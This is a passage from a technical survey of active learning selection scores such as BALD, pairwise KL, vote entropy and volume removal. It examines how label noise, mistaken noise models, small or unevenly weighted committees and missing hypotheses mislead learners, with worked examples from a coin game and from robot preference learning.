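Statisticians used this bound to choose experiments long before it was used in active learning. Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, considered a researcher who has several mathematical models of one process, such as a chemical reaction, and must decide which conditions to test next. They wanted the experiment with the largest expected fall in entropy over the models. Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968) explain in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria* that this required a difficult integral, so Box and Hill maximised an upper bound instead. Their bound, the right-hand side of the inequality above, sums the KL divergences in both directions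 for every pair of models, weighting each pair by the product of the two models' posterior probabilities.

The integral was hard to compute because the outcome of such an experiment is a continuous measurement. Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues (2018), in *GPdoemd*, note that the Jensen-Shannon divergence has no workable formula even when every model predicts a normal distribution, whereas the pairwise bound does. With a handful of possible labels, BALD is a short sum that is easy to compute.

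Meeter and colleagues thought it strange to maximise an upper bound on the information, since a high upper bound doesn't guarantee that the information is high. They also warned that the bound can favour experiments that mainly concern improbable hypotheses. Suppose one of eight members gives "yes" a probability of 0.999 and the other seven give it 0.001. This input has a higher pairwise KL than input A (2.18 bits against 1.91) but a lower BALD (0.53 bits against 0.71).

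They observed that with only two hypotheses, the bound selects the same experiment whatever the posterior is. Suppose hypothesis 1 gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 on one input and 0.01 on another, and hypothesis 2 swaps these probabilities. Pairwise KL scores the two inputs equally at every posterior. But if hypothesis 1 has a probability of 0.9, the information gain is 0.08 bits for the first input and 0.15 bits for the second.

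Choosing by disagreement can lead to a larger error when the outcomes are measurements. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (2026) still uses the Box-Hill criterion as a baseline for automated experiments, and shows that for two models with equal normal noise the criterion reduces to the squared distance between their predictions. For several models with the same noise, it is proportional to the variance of the predictions. Suppose four equally probable models predict 0, 0, 20 and 20 in one experiment and 0, 6, 12 and 18 in another, with a noise standard deviation of 1. The variances are 100 and 45, so the criterion selects the first experiment. That experiment can only show which pair contains the right model, giving 1 bit of information. The second would almost certainly identify the right model, giving 1.99 bits. Olofsson and colleagues report that other researchers had criticised the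 criterion for favouring experiments with such clustered predictions.

The criterion could still work well in practice. Meeter and colleagues simulated the task of finding the one coin in a set whose probability of heads differed from the rest. In one case with three coins, the Box-Hill rule needed an average of 140 flips, compared with 201 for Herman Chernoff's method and 115 for an improved version of it. The exact information gain would usually select the same coin as the bound in this task, so the result is little help in judging how much performance is lost by using the bound.

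Steck and Jaakkola compared the bound, pairwise KL, with average KL, using committees of only two models to recover a network of 37 variables. The learner with pairwise KL finished with an edge error of 46, against 56 with average KL. It manipulated about nine variables at a time, and the other learner fewer than two. Pairwise KL did better because average KL cannot exceed 1 bit with only two committee members, which leaves little room to reward larger experiments. In a second network, where the learner could manipulate at most one variable, average KL did slightly better.

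The computational case against pairwise KL is weaker than it looks. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) objects that the number of pairs grows with the square of the committee's size. But Steck and Jaakkola rewrote the sum so that it needs only one pass over the members:

$$\sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_i \,\|\, P_j) = \sum_m w_m \sum_y \big(P_m(y) - \bar P(y)\big)\log_2 P_m(y).$$

*Variance-Gated Ensembles* also leaves out the comparison of each member with itself. With equal weights, this multiplies every score by $k/(k-1)$, so the ranking doesn't change.

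Tighter bounds are available when BALD itself is hard to compute. One of them is

$$\mathrm{BALD} \le -\sum_i w_i \log_2 \sum_j w_j\, 2^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_i \| P_j)}.$$

*Active Discrimination Learning for Gaussian Process Models* (2022) gives this expression for normal predictions but lists it as a lower bound, when it is an upper bound because the logarithm is concave. On input A the bound is 0.90 bits, above the true value of 0.71 and well below the pairwise value of 1.91. On the input with one dissenter among eight it is 0.54 bits, so it ranks the two inputs correctly.

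The average Jensen-Shannon divergence over pairs of members is a lower bound on the information gain, because a label cannot give more information about which of two randomly drawn members produced it than about which member of the whole committee did. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this average as a bounded alternative to pairwise KL. If the pairs are drawn with replacement, the score is 0.36 bits for input A and 0.22 bits for the input with one dissenter, which is again the right order.

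### Conditions and guarantees

| Condition | Score | Relation to BALD |
|---|---|---|
| Same members and weights; consensus averages the probabilities | Average KL to the consensus | Equal |
| Every member is certain of its label | Vote entropy and consensus entropy | Equal |
| Average member entropy is the same for every input | Consensus entropy | Same ranking |
| Average member entropy varies by at most $r$ bits | Consensus entropy | Chosen input is within $r$ bits of the best |
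| Two labels, one error rate below 50% for all members and inputs | Vote entropy | Same ranking |
| Three or more labels, one error rate above zero | Vote entropy | Ranking can reverse |
| Normal consensus, equal normal noise at every input | Variance of predicted values | Same ranking |
| Two labels, small differences relative to the rarer label's probability | Variance divided by $2p(1-p)\ln 2$ | Approximately equal |
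| Any committee | Average pairwise KL | Never lower, but ranking can reverse |

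## Ambiguous inputs and unreliable labels

When a pool mixes clear inputs with ones that nobody could label reliably, the scores rank the inputs differently. Consensus entropy gives A, B and C the same score, and vote entropy gives A and C the same score, but labelling A, B and C yields 0.714, 0 and 0.007 bits respectively.

In the coin game, A might be a sharp picture of the agent touching a coin halfway along a level. The person can see what happened, and their answer depends on what they mean by success. B might be a picture too dark to show the agent or the coin, so the person guesses. C might show a faint smudge beside the agent that could be a coin or part of the scenery. Someone who cares about coins says "yes" slightly more often than "no", but the answer still feels like a guess. It would take at least 99 labels for pictures like C to match the information in one label for A.

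Noisy inputs also keep their high scores as learning goes on. Suppose the person answers "yes" to A. Hypotheses 1 and 2 now share 95% of the probability, and the learner needs to find out which is right.

| Input, after a "yes" to A | Consensus entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|
| Near copy of A | 0.453 | 0.167 |
| B (all undecided) | 1 | 0 |
| C (slight split) | 0.994 | 0.001 |
| D (one dissenter) | 0.9985 | 0.712 |

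D separates hypotheses 1 and 2, so its BALD score has risen from 0.562 to 0.712 bits. A learner that uses consensus entropy would choose B instead, by a margin of 0.0015 bits. B's label doesn't change the posterior, so other pictures like B keep their score of 1 bit, and the learner could keep choosing them until none are left in the pool. Houlsby and colleagues cite earlier demonstrations in which such learners repeatedly requested labels for inputs near the boundary between classes or in noisy regions.

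### Noisy points on the boundary

Houlsby and colleagues built an artificial dataset that provokes this failure, with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. A second had a block of uninformative points far from the boundary, and a third was the checkerboard, where each class forms several separate regions. They also used eight real datasets from the public UCI repository and three preference tasks made from data with numerical labels. They compared BALD with random choice, consensus entropy, vote-based committees of 2 and 100 members, and five other methods.

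The vote-based committees and consensus entropy did poorly on the noisy boundary. Votes protect a learner from some noise, as in Argamon-Engelson and Dagan's coin machine, but only when the probability of heads is clearly above or below 0.5.

Suppose one colour is exactly fair. After $N$ flips, the observed proportion of heads differs from 0.5 by about as much as the members' probabilities differ from that proportion, so the share of members voting "heads" is about equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, however large $N$ is. The vote entropy of a large committee therefore averages 0.72 bits after both 100 and 10,000 flips, while BALD falls to about $0.72/N$ bits, or 0.0007 bits after 1,000 flips. Points on a noisy boundary behave like fair coins, and adding members to the committee doesn't lower their vote entropy.

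On the real datasets, vote-based committees were often only slightly worse than BALD. Houlsby and colleagues counted how many more labels than BALD each method needed to reach 97.5% of the performance from labelling the whole pool. The closest method, which estimates future errors directly, needed a median of 1.4 more labels, but it also required much more computation and access to the test inputs. Vote-based committees and consensus entropy also came close, though both needed more labels than BALD on at least three quarters of the classification datasets. Most of the real datasets appeared to have little noise, so the small gap is weak evidence that votes are safe on data with uneven noise.

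Selecting inputs for information gain can also lead to poor choices. The informative vector machine, an earlier method, measures the fall in entropy of an approximate posterior and can take a point's label into account before selecting it. In the noisy block it favoured points from one class, which reduced the approximate entropy quickly but artificially. BALD sometimes did badly on the first few labels, possibly because the model's fixed settings made it overfit. Houlsby and colleagues suggest choosing the first few inputs at random.

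### Two identical options

Noise can mislead a learner even more when it designs its own questions. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, studied robots that learn what a person wants by showing two or more possible movements and asking which is best. Each hypothesis is a set of weights on features such as speed and distance from obstacles, and a movement's reward $R$ is the weighted sum of its features. The learner assumes that a person chooses movement $\xi_k$ from the question $Q$ with probability

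$$P(\xi_k \mid Q) = \frac{\exp R(\xi_k)}{\sum_{\xi \in Q} \exp R(\xi)},$$

so the choice is nearly certain when one reward is much higher and close to random when the rewards are close.

A popular way to choose such questions was *volume removal*. Before the answer, the probabilities of the hypotheses add up to 1. If the learner multiplies each one by the probability it gave to answer $q$, and doesn't rescale, the new total is the consensus probability $\bar P(q)$. The answer has removed a "volume" of $1-\bar P(q)$. Since answer $q$ has probability $\bar P(q)$, the expected volume removed is

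$$\sum_q \bar P(q)\big(1-\bar P(q)\big) = 1 - \sum_q \bar P(q)^2.$$

In practice the robot draws $M$ hypotheses from the posterior, adds up their probabilities for each answer, and looks for the question whose totals have the smallest sum of squares. That sum is $M^2\sum_q \bar P(q)^2$, so minimizing it maximizes the expression above, which statisticians call the *Gini impurity* of the consensus.

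With $K$ options, the highest possible volume-removal score is $1-1/K$, and a question reaches it whenever the consensus makes all the answers equally likely. Showing the same movement $K$ times reaches this maximum, because every hypothesis gives each copy a probability of $1/K$. But the question's information gain is zero, the lowest possible, because every hypothesis makes the same prediction as the consensus.

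Bıyık and colleagues state the result about identical options as a theorem. Their printed proof squares each hypothesis's probabilities before averaging them, whereas their algorithm squares the average (the consensus). The proof's version would give a score of 0 to a question that every hypothesis answers with certainty. The algorithm's version gives such a question 0.5 if the hypotheses split evenly, the same score as two identical options, which is the tie they describe in the text.

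When questions have two options, volume removal ranks them in the same order as consensus entropy. It scores inputs A, B and C at 0.5 and D at 0.399, even though B's score comes entirely from label noise.

In the paper's example of a bad question, a household robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate. Any preferred speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely, so the robot asks whether the person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1. Suppose the reward falls by 1 for each metre per second away from the preferred speed. The two rewards then differ by at most 0.2, so the person picks the better option at most 55% of the time, and the answer gives 0.007 bits of information. A choice between 2 and 8 metres per second gives 0.76 bits. Volume removal scores the two questions equally because the consensus probability of each answer is one half in both.

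Robots that used volume removal still learned reasonably well, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to imperfect optimization. The search usually stopped at a question that was only locally optimal, and such questions can be more informative than the trivial one.

### Easy questions in practice

BALD avoids the trivial question without an extra rule about difficulty, because it subtracts the person's expected uncertainty about the answer. Bıyık and colleagues tested it against volume removal on four simulated tasks: an abstract system with six-dimensional states, a car sharing a road with another vehicle, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and an arm that reaches past obstacles. For each task, they simulated 100 people with random preferences and let the robot choose from 500,000 pairs of random movements. They measured how closely the direction of the posterior weights matched that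 of the true weights.

The robot learned faster with information gain on all four tasks. The simulated people also made fewer mistakes, especially on early questions, where a wrong answer can mislead the learner the longest.

Adding an "About Equal" option helped both methods. Bıyık and colleagues modelled it with a threshold $\delta$ for the smallest difference in reward that a person can perceive. With $\delta = 1$, their setting, a person shown two identical options would choose "About Equal" 46% of the time and each movement 27% of the time. The volume removal score is then 0.642, below the maximum of 0.667 for three answers, so identical options are no longer the best question. But they still score higher than a question that splits the hypotheses evenly and that every person would answer with certainty, which scores only 0.5 because nobody would choose "About Equal".

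The researchers then tested the questions on people. Fifteen participants answered questions about the simulated car and the tossing robot, and 12 about a physical Fetch robot arm. Each person first ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers, and then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each method, without knowing which method produced which question. In all three settings, participants rated the information gain questions as significantly easier (p < 0.005). With those questions, they also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, and the difference was significant for the car and the tossing robot.

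At the end, participants compared the behaviour that each method had taught the simulated robots. They significantly preferred the behaviour learned with information gain for both the car and the tossing robot (p < 0.05). The comparison excluded the physical arm because planning its best movement took too much computation. The samples are small, but these results matter more than the ease ratings because an easy question is useful only if the robot learns from it.

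*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), a longer journal paper, repeats these results and adds a study in which 15 people taught the arm with one demonstration and 15 questions chosen by volume removal. One participant complained that it was "tricky to understand/infer what the preferences were". The paper also mentions a warning from later research that easy questions can lead people to believe the robot hasn't understood something it has learned.

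The journal version drops one claim from 2019, that choosing one question at a time is guaranteed to come close to the best sequence. The guarantee requires that an answer never make a later question more informative, and information gain doesn't meet this condition. For example, a "yes" to A raised the information gain of input D from 0.562 to 0.712 bits.

Both versions keep a stopping rule, which ends the questions when no question's information gain exceeds its burden on the person. In simulations, the rule stopped the questions close to the best moment. However, the proof assumes that the later questions are fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a robot that adapts them to the answers.

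### When the noise setting is wrong

BALD subtracts the noise that the hypotheses predict, which may differ from the mistakes people make. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on an accurate model of the person. The user studies are somewhat reassuring, because information gain still did better even though real people are unlikely to follow the model exactly.

A small example shows what an inaccurate model can cost. Two equally probable hypotheses predict opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. The learner assumes that a person answers wrongly with probability $a$, but the true error rate is $e$. After one answer, the learner gives the true hypothesis a probability of $1-a$ if the answer was right and $a$ if it was wrong. If the learner is scored by the base-two logarithm of that probability, the score changes on average by

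$$1 + (1-e)\log_2(1-a) + e\log_2 a \;=\; 1 - H_{\mathrm b}(e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(e \,\|\, a).$$

Here $1-H_{\mathrm b}(e)$ is the information the answer actually carries. The KL divergence from the true mix of right and wrong answers to the assumed mix is the loss from assuming the wrong error rate.

| Assumed error rate | True error rate | BALD score (bits) | Average change in log score (bits) | Posterior of the favoured hypothesis | Correct posterior |
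|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 40% | 0.714 | −0.773 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 5% | 0.029 | 0.234 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A learner that assumes too little noise computes an expected gain of 0.714 bits from a question, but on average the answer leaves it worse off than no answer would. In 16% of cases the first two answers are both wrong, and the learner then gives the wrong hypothesis a probability of 0.997. The BALD score of a third question of the same kind falls to 0.01 bits, so the learner selects other questions and may never correct the mistake.

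Assuming too much noise is safer than assuming too little, but it wastes labels. The learner needs eight more labels for one answer than for the other to give a hypothesis a probability of 0.95. If people are right 95% of the time, this takes about nine labels, although one would justify the same confidence.

Using the same wrong error rate for every yes-or-no question doesn't change how the learner ranks the questions. Mistakes that depend on the input are harder to handle. Suppose a robot's gripper brushes a glass for a fraction of a second in one of two video clips. Hypotheses that penalize touching the glass give a high probability to the person choosing the other clip, so the BALD score can be high, but many people will miss the contact. The choice formula allows for mistakes when two rewards are close, but here they are far apart.

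If a learner underestimates the noise on some inputs, it can still select them, and labeling them more than once will produce contradictory labels that reveal the error. If it overestimates the noise, it avoids those inputs and so collects no labels that could correct the estimate. Labeling a few inputs twice, including some with low scores, checks for both errors and requires few extra labels.

The learner can also estimate the noise. Bıyık and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated people whose thresholds for answering "About Equal" varied from 0 to 2. A robot that had to learn each person's threshold did somewhat worse than one that knew it, but better than one that didn't offer "About Equal" as an answer. The version they tested values information about the threshold as highly as information about the person's preferences, so the robot may use some questions to learn how precise the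 person is. Sporring describes another method, by Yan and colleagues, that estimates how reliable each annotator is on each input and chooses the input and annotator together.

### People who disagree with each other

Labels can contradict each other without anyone making a mistake, because people's preferences differ. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) gives the example of a robot putting away a banana. The middle shelf is for fruit but is full, the top shelf holds cooked meals, and the bottom one holds toys. Suppose half of the people always choose the top shelf and half always choose the bottom one. A learner that pools their answers and assumes a single set of preferences will rate the two shelves equally. BALD then treats the question as ambiguous and drops it, although each person could answer it with certainty.

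Acting on the average can be worse than following either group. In another of Bıyık's examples, a car turning left across traffic meets an oncoming car that a truck had hidden. An aggressive driver avoids a crash by speeding up and a timid driver avoids it by braking hard, but a compromise between the two may cause a crash.

Adding hypotheses about groups of people doesn't always solve the problem, because pairwise answers may not reveal the groups. Suppose half of one population ranks three options X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X. In a second population, half rank them Y, X, Z and half Z, X, Y. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly in both populations. No number of anonymous pairwise answers could distinguish them, so the mutual information between those answers and the choice of population is zero. Asking one person to rank all three options would distinguish them.

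Bıyık therefore asks for rankings and models each one as coming from one of several groups of unknown size. Recording who gave each answer also helps, but he points out that learning about each person separately needs more data. He adds that one person can belong to different groups at different times, as when a timid driver is in a hurry. Even a richer model has to assume something about which differences are errors. Sporring makes this point about Zhang and colleagues' method for medical images, which estimates both a consensus label and each annotator's pattern of confusion.

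### A labeller with the same misconception

Consistent errors may be the most damaging. Suppose the designer of the coin game wants the agent to get the coin but hires a labeller who has seen only ordinary levels and thinks the aim is to go right. BALD still correctly selects a picture where the coin lies halfway along the level, but the labeller's answer favours "go right" nine times in ten. If the learner assumes a 10% error rate, the first label reduces its log score by 2 bits on average, and further labels from the same person make it more certain of the wrong goal.

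None of the selection scores can detect a labeller's fixed misconception, because the labeller's answers fit one of the hypotheses. Asking the same person again doesn't help either, because the misconception affects all of their answers, while BALD assumes the answers are independent given the true hypothesis.

Suppose one labeller in five has misunderstood the goal, whichever goal is intended, and everyone slips 10% of the time. Five answers favour "go right". If they all come from one person, the correct posterior for "go right" is 0.80, but a learner that allows only for slips would put it at 0.99998. If they come from five different people, the correct posterior is 0.995. Spreading questions across labellers therefore protects against a misconception held by a minority. If most labellers share the misconception, more labels will strengthen the error, so the designer has to check what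 the labellers think the question means.

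## Committees that misrepresent what is uncertain

A selection score depends only on the committee's predictions, so it can mislead the learner even when the person answers reliably. A BALD score computed exactly from those predictions can still be far from the expected information gain under the true posterior. The other scores share this weakness because they use the same predictions.

### Too few members

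Suppose a hypothesis has 5% of the posterior and the learner draws five committee members at random. The chance that the committee misses that hypothesis is $0.95^5$, or 77%. The learner would need 59 members to bring this chance below 5%. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) warns that small ensembles systematically undersample improbable predictions, which especially distorts the estimate of disagreement.

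The limit of $\log_2 k$ bits for $k$ members can matter even for a single label. A committee of five can measure at most 2.3 bits of information from a label with ten possible values, although the label could provide up to 3.3 bits.

Below that limit, a sampled committee still understates the gain on average. The average member entropy is right on average, but the consensus entropy is too low. Entropy is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality

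$$\mathbb{E}\big[H(\bar P_k)\big] \le H\big(\mathbb{E}[\bar P_k]\big),$$

where $\bar P_k$ is the consensus of $k$ sampled members and the right-hand side is the consensus entropy under the full posterior. Suppose the posterior is evenly split between hypotheses that are certain of "yes" and hypotheses that are certain of "no". Two sampled members disagree half of the time, which gives a score of 1 bit, and agree the other half, which gives zero. The average is 0.5 bits, but the true gain is 1 bit.

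| Members | Average score, even split (true gain 1) | Average score, one dissenting hypothesis at 5% (true gain 0.286) | Chance that the dissenter is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.095 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.832 | 0.169 | 77% |
| 10 | 0.923 | 0.212 | 60% |

On average, the score from a five-member committee is 83% of the true gain for the even split but only 59% for the test of the improbable hypothesis, so small committees are biased towards questions about popular hypotheses. Scores also vary widely between committees of this size. The score for the second input is usually zero, but in a fifth of committees it is 0.72 bits, more than twice the true gain.

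Small committees also make rare, confident dissent look like label noise. Suppose one hypothesis in a thousand gives "yes" a probability of 1 and the rest give it 0. The consensus entropy is 0.0114 bits, all of it information about the hypotheses. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues prove in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) that, for yes-or-no labels, a committee with a consensus this confident disagrees most when all but one of its members are certain. In a committee of five with the same consensus, this means that four members give "yes" a probability of 0, the fifth gives it 0.005, and BALD is only 0.0023 bits. The other four fifths of the entropy looks like label noise.

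They correct the average bias with the jackknife, a standard statistical method that recomputes the score with each member left out in turn:

$$\mathrm{BALD}_{\text{jack}} = k\,\mathrm{BALD} - (k-1)\,\overline{\mathrm{BALD}}_{-1},$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{BALD}}_{-1}$ is the average of those recomputed scores. For two members and the even split, the corrected score is 2 bits if they disagree and zero if they agree. That averages to the correct 1 bit, but no yes-or-no label can provide 2 bits. The correction also can't restore an absent hypothesis, because a committee whose members all make the same prediction scores zero with or without it.

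Drawing a new committee after every label is more useful, because a hypothesis missing from one committee can appear in a later one, which cannot happen with a fixed ensemble. If the hypothesis keeps its 5% share, the chance that twelve consecutive committees of five all omit it is below 5%.

### Weights that don't match the posterior

Equal votes exaggerated the second picture's score in the coin game, and the error grows as the posterior becomes more lopsided. If two hypotheses predict opposite labels with certainty and have posterior probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, a label provides 0.194 bits on average, but equal votes give a BALD score of 1 bit.

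The error can also change which input the learner chooses. Suppose three hypotheses have posterior probabilities of 0.485, 0.485 and 0.03. One input separates the improbable hypothesis from the other two, and another separates the two probable ones. With equal votes, both inputs split the committee two to one and score 0.918 bits, so the learner could choose either. The true gains are 0.194 bits for the first input and 0.999 bits for the second.

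Ensembles of neural networks are prone to this error because the learner usually weights every network equally. The number of networks that reach a hypothesis depends on how easily training finds it, which need not match its probability. The learner can instead weight each network by the probability that network gave to the observed labels. If the networks were trained on those labels, however, the learner counts the same evidence twice, so the labels have to be new to them.

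Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* by training the members once and weighting them with labels collected later. Member $m$ gets a weight proportional to $\exp(-L_m)$, where $L_m$ is its total loss on the new labels. If the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the member gives each label, this is Bayes' rule with equal starting weights. For classification they count mistakes instead, because under the logarithmic loss one wrong label can reduce a good member's weight almost to zero.

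The two losses can produce quite different weights. If one member gave the observed label a probability of 0.95 and another gave it 0.05, Bayes' rule gives them weights of 0.95 and 0.05, while counting mistakes gives 0.73 and 0.27. Counting mistakes is safer when labels are unreliable, but the resulting weights are not ordinary posterior probabilities, so BALD computed from them is not the expected information gain as Lindley defined it.

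### Members that share a shortcut

Suppose a designer trains five networks on ordinary levels of the coin game, each from a different random start. If training leads to "go right" 98% of the time, there is a 90% chance that all five networks learn it. If they do, they agree about a picture of the coin halfway along the level, so BALD is close to zero and the learner doesn't request a label for it. With ten networks, the chance that all of them learn "go right" is still 82%.

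The networks agree because they all find the same rule easy to learn, and BALD cannot distinguish this from agreement that the labels justify. In a 2026 study cited by Paplhám and colleagues, Jiménez and colleagues retrained models on many datasets generated by a known artificial process. Methods meant to measure epistemic uncertainty captured only part of the variation between the trained models and none of their bias.

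Averaging inside the members can also hide disagreement. Suppose each member is itself the average of ten hypotheses drawn from the even, noiseless split. Most members then predict something near 0.5, and even with a very large committee BALD is 0.08 bits instead of 1. BALD treats the rest of the uncertainty as label noise because it is inside the members. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* demonstrates this effect with 24 image classifiers. As they were combined into larger groups, disagreement between the groups on unfamiliar images collapsed.

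The same paper suggests that a wide network may do similar averaging internally, which would explain why wider networks disagreed less while their accuracy stayed about the same. Christensen and colleagues also found less disagreement in larger networks. In their largest, with 41 million parameters, disagreement made up only about 20% of the total uncertainty. In both studies, however, larger networks were somewhat better at flagging unfamiliar images. Low disagreement scores can therefore still rank inputs usefully, at least for that task. They are more dangerous for a learner that stops requesting labels when every score falls below a threshold.

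### When the intended hypothesis is missing

No selection score can find the designer's intended goal if no committee member represents it. Suppose the committee contains "go right" and "go to the wall" but not "get the coin". For a picture of an agent that has run past the coin to the wall, both members give "yes" a probability of 0.9, so BALD is zero. Even if the person answered "no", the weights wouldn't change, because both members give that answer the same 0.1 probability, as a labelling mistake.

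Repeated surprises would expose the problem, because under either hypothesis the probability that five pictures like this would all get a "no" is only 0.00001. But the surprises come from inputs that score zero, so the learner has to label some inputs at random to find them. If the missing hypothesis differs from every member on 5% of inputs, labeling 59 random inputs gives a 95% chance of including at least one where it differs.

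When the model is wrong, choosing informative inputs can make its predictions worse than choosing inputs at random. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, fit a straight line to noisy labels from the curve $y = 1 + 2x - 0.5x^2$. Suppose future inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The predictions of straight lines always vary most at one end of the range, so a learner that maximizes expected information gain selects only −1 and 1. With many labels, it settles on the line $0.5 + 2x$, which has an average squared error of 0.133. A learner that chose inputs at random would approach the best line, $0.83 + 2x$, which has an error of 0.022.

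Tang and colleagues divide the error of a fitted model $\hat f$ into three parts. If $f^*$ is the true function and $\bar f$ is the best function the model can represent, the error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - \bar f)^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)\big],$$

averaged over future inputs. For the line fitted at the two ends, the terms are 0.022, 0.111 and 0. More labels cannot reduce the first term. The last term can be positive or negative in more complicated models, so the choice of inputs can either amplify the model's built-in error or partly cancel it.

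Their method multiplies expected information gain by two factors. One favours inputs that make the labelled set resemble future inputs, and the other inputs where the current fit is far from an estimate of the best available fit. They tested it on the straight-line problem, on locating sound sources and on choosing when to take blood samples after a drug dose. It had the lowest error in all three when the model was wrong. In the sound task, the error from plain information gain rose slightly as labels accumulated. The full method chose the least representative inputs in the sound and drug tasks, so resemblance to future inputs doesn't explain its success there.

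Other researchers change how the learner updates its beliefs. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, address outliers and wrong assumptions about noise. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* calls it ad hoc to simply put a more robust posterior into the formula for information gain. It instead treats the choice of experiment as a max-min problem, in which the learner prepares for the worst case. These methods can limit the damage from a wrong model, but they don't add a goal that was left out of the hypotheses.

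### Committees made to disagree

A designer can also build the committee so that its members differ. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan describe a 1994 approach by Cohn and colleagues that places members at the border of the version space, as far apart as the labels allow. The members then disagree whenever a label would rule out some hypotheses. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan preferred to draw members at random, partly because the border is hard to find.

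Melville and Mooney (2004), in *Diverse Ensembles for Active Learning*, made committee members differ by using artificial training data. Their method adds decision trees to a committee one at a time. Before training each new tree, it generates artificial inputs that resemble the real ones and gives them labels to which the current committee assigns low probability. It then trains the tree on the real and artificial data together, and discards the tree if it increases the committee's error on the real labels. The method stops at 15 trees or after 50 attempts.

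Melville and Mooney tested this on 15 datasets, choosing inputs with small margins between the two most probable labels. On average, the learner needed 78% as many labels as the same kind of committee trained on random inputs. It also needed fewer labels than committees built by bagging or boosting, two standard ensemble methods, on ten of the datasets. The committees also make the predictions, so better predictions could explain part of the gain. To check, they let each kind of committee choose inputs for the same predictor. The deliberately varied committee chose best on all four datasets, but they had picked them because the method already did well there.

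*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) applies the idea to neural networks that learn shortcuts. It uses one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which is a hypothesis. Training fits every head to the known labels and, on unlabelled inputs from the new setting, minimises the mutual information between each pair of heads' predictions. An optional third loss term keeps a head from giving every new input the same label.

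An example of the method uses labelled photos of cows on grass and camels on sand. One head can learn to recognise the animal and another the background. If the unlabelled photos include all four combinations of animal and background equally often, these two heads agree on half of them and their predictions are independent. Training for maximum disagreement could instead produce a head that uses only the background and reverses the other head's predictions on new photos.

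The learner then requests labels for the inputs where the heads' predictions differ most, and keeps the head that gets the most labels right. The researchers tested this on photos of birds in which every labelled waterbird was over water and every labelled landbird over land. The table shows each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Every method had two members.

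| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble, averaged | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, best member chosen with new labels | 36.0% |
| Heads trained to differ, best head chosen with new labels | 82.4% |

Asking good questions gained the ordinary ensemble almost nothing, because neither of its members had learned to recognise the birds well.

Later work found that this success depends heavily on the setup. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied how often the shortcut gave the right answer on the unlabelled inputs. A version of Lee, Yao and Finn's method worked best when the shortcut was right half the time, while D-BAT, a similar method that trains models to disagree outright, worked best when it was always wrong. At other rates, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Replacing the best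 combination of network and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and using more than two hypotheses gave no meaningful improvement.

Benoit and colleagues also prove that a varied set of hypotheses need not include an accurate one. For $n$ new inputs with yes-or-no labels, there can be $2n-1$ hypotheses that are each right on at most half of the inputs, even though any two of them agree on at most half. Suppose four inputs all have the true label "yes". Six hypotheses can each predict "yes" for a different pair of inputs, and a seventh can predict "no" for all four. Any two of the seven agree on at most two inputs, and none gets more than two right. Real training does better only because networks tend to learn some patterns before others, and those tendencies have to suit the task.

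The method that weights members with later labels has the same limit. It relies on fixed random networks to keep the heads different, and weighting has no effect if the heads all learn the same function. It beat the unweighted average on only one of five image and text datasets where the data changed between training and testing. Lee, Williams and colleagues suspect that their heads had not learned the right behaviour.

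When deliberate variety works, the heads disagree on exactly the inputs whose labels can distinguish between them, such as a cow in the desert. But the size of the disagreement does not measure expected information gain, because the members are not draws from the posterior. In the high-low game, two members placed at the ends of the remaining interval disagree about every input inside it, so every input scores 1 bit. A label actually provides 1 bit at the midpoint, but only 0.08 bits at an input 1% of the way along the interval.

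The known labels can't supply the missing weights either, because all the heads fit them about equally well. Giving the heads equal weight assumes that they are equally probable. If the designer thinks there is only a 3% chance that the background is what matters, labelling the cow in the desert is worth 0.194 bits, even if the two heads disagree completely. With two heads, the weights hardly affect which input is chosen, and in one of Lee, Yao and Finn's tests a single label was enough to identify the better head. With many heads, the learner needs weights to rank the inputs, and the designer has to set them by judgement until new labels arrive.

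## Hypotheses that need not be told apart

Even a committee that represents the posterior perfectly can lead the learner to request labels that nobody needs. Suppose the agent in the coin game will only play ordinary levels, where the coin lies at the right-hand wall. "Get the coin" and "go right" then lead to the same behaviour in every level it plays. A picture of a coin halfway along the level still has a BALD score of 0.53 bits, because its label would help show which hypothesis is true. The learner would request that label before the label of any lower-scoring picture of an ordinary level.

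### Guarantees for choosing one test at a time

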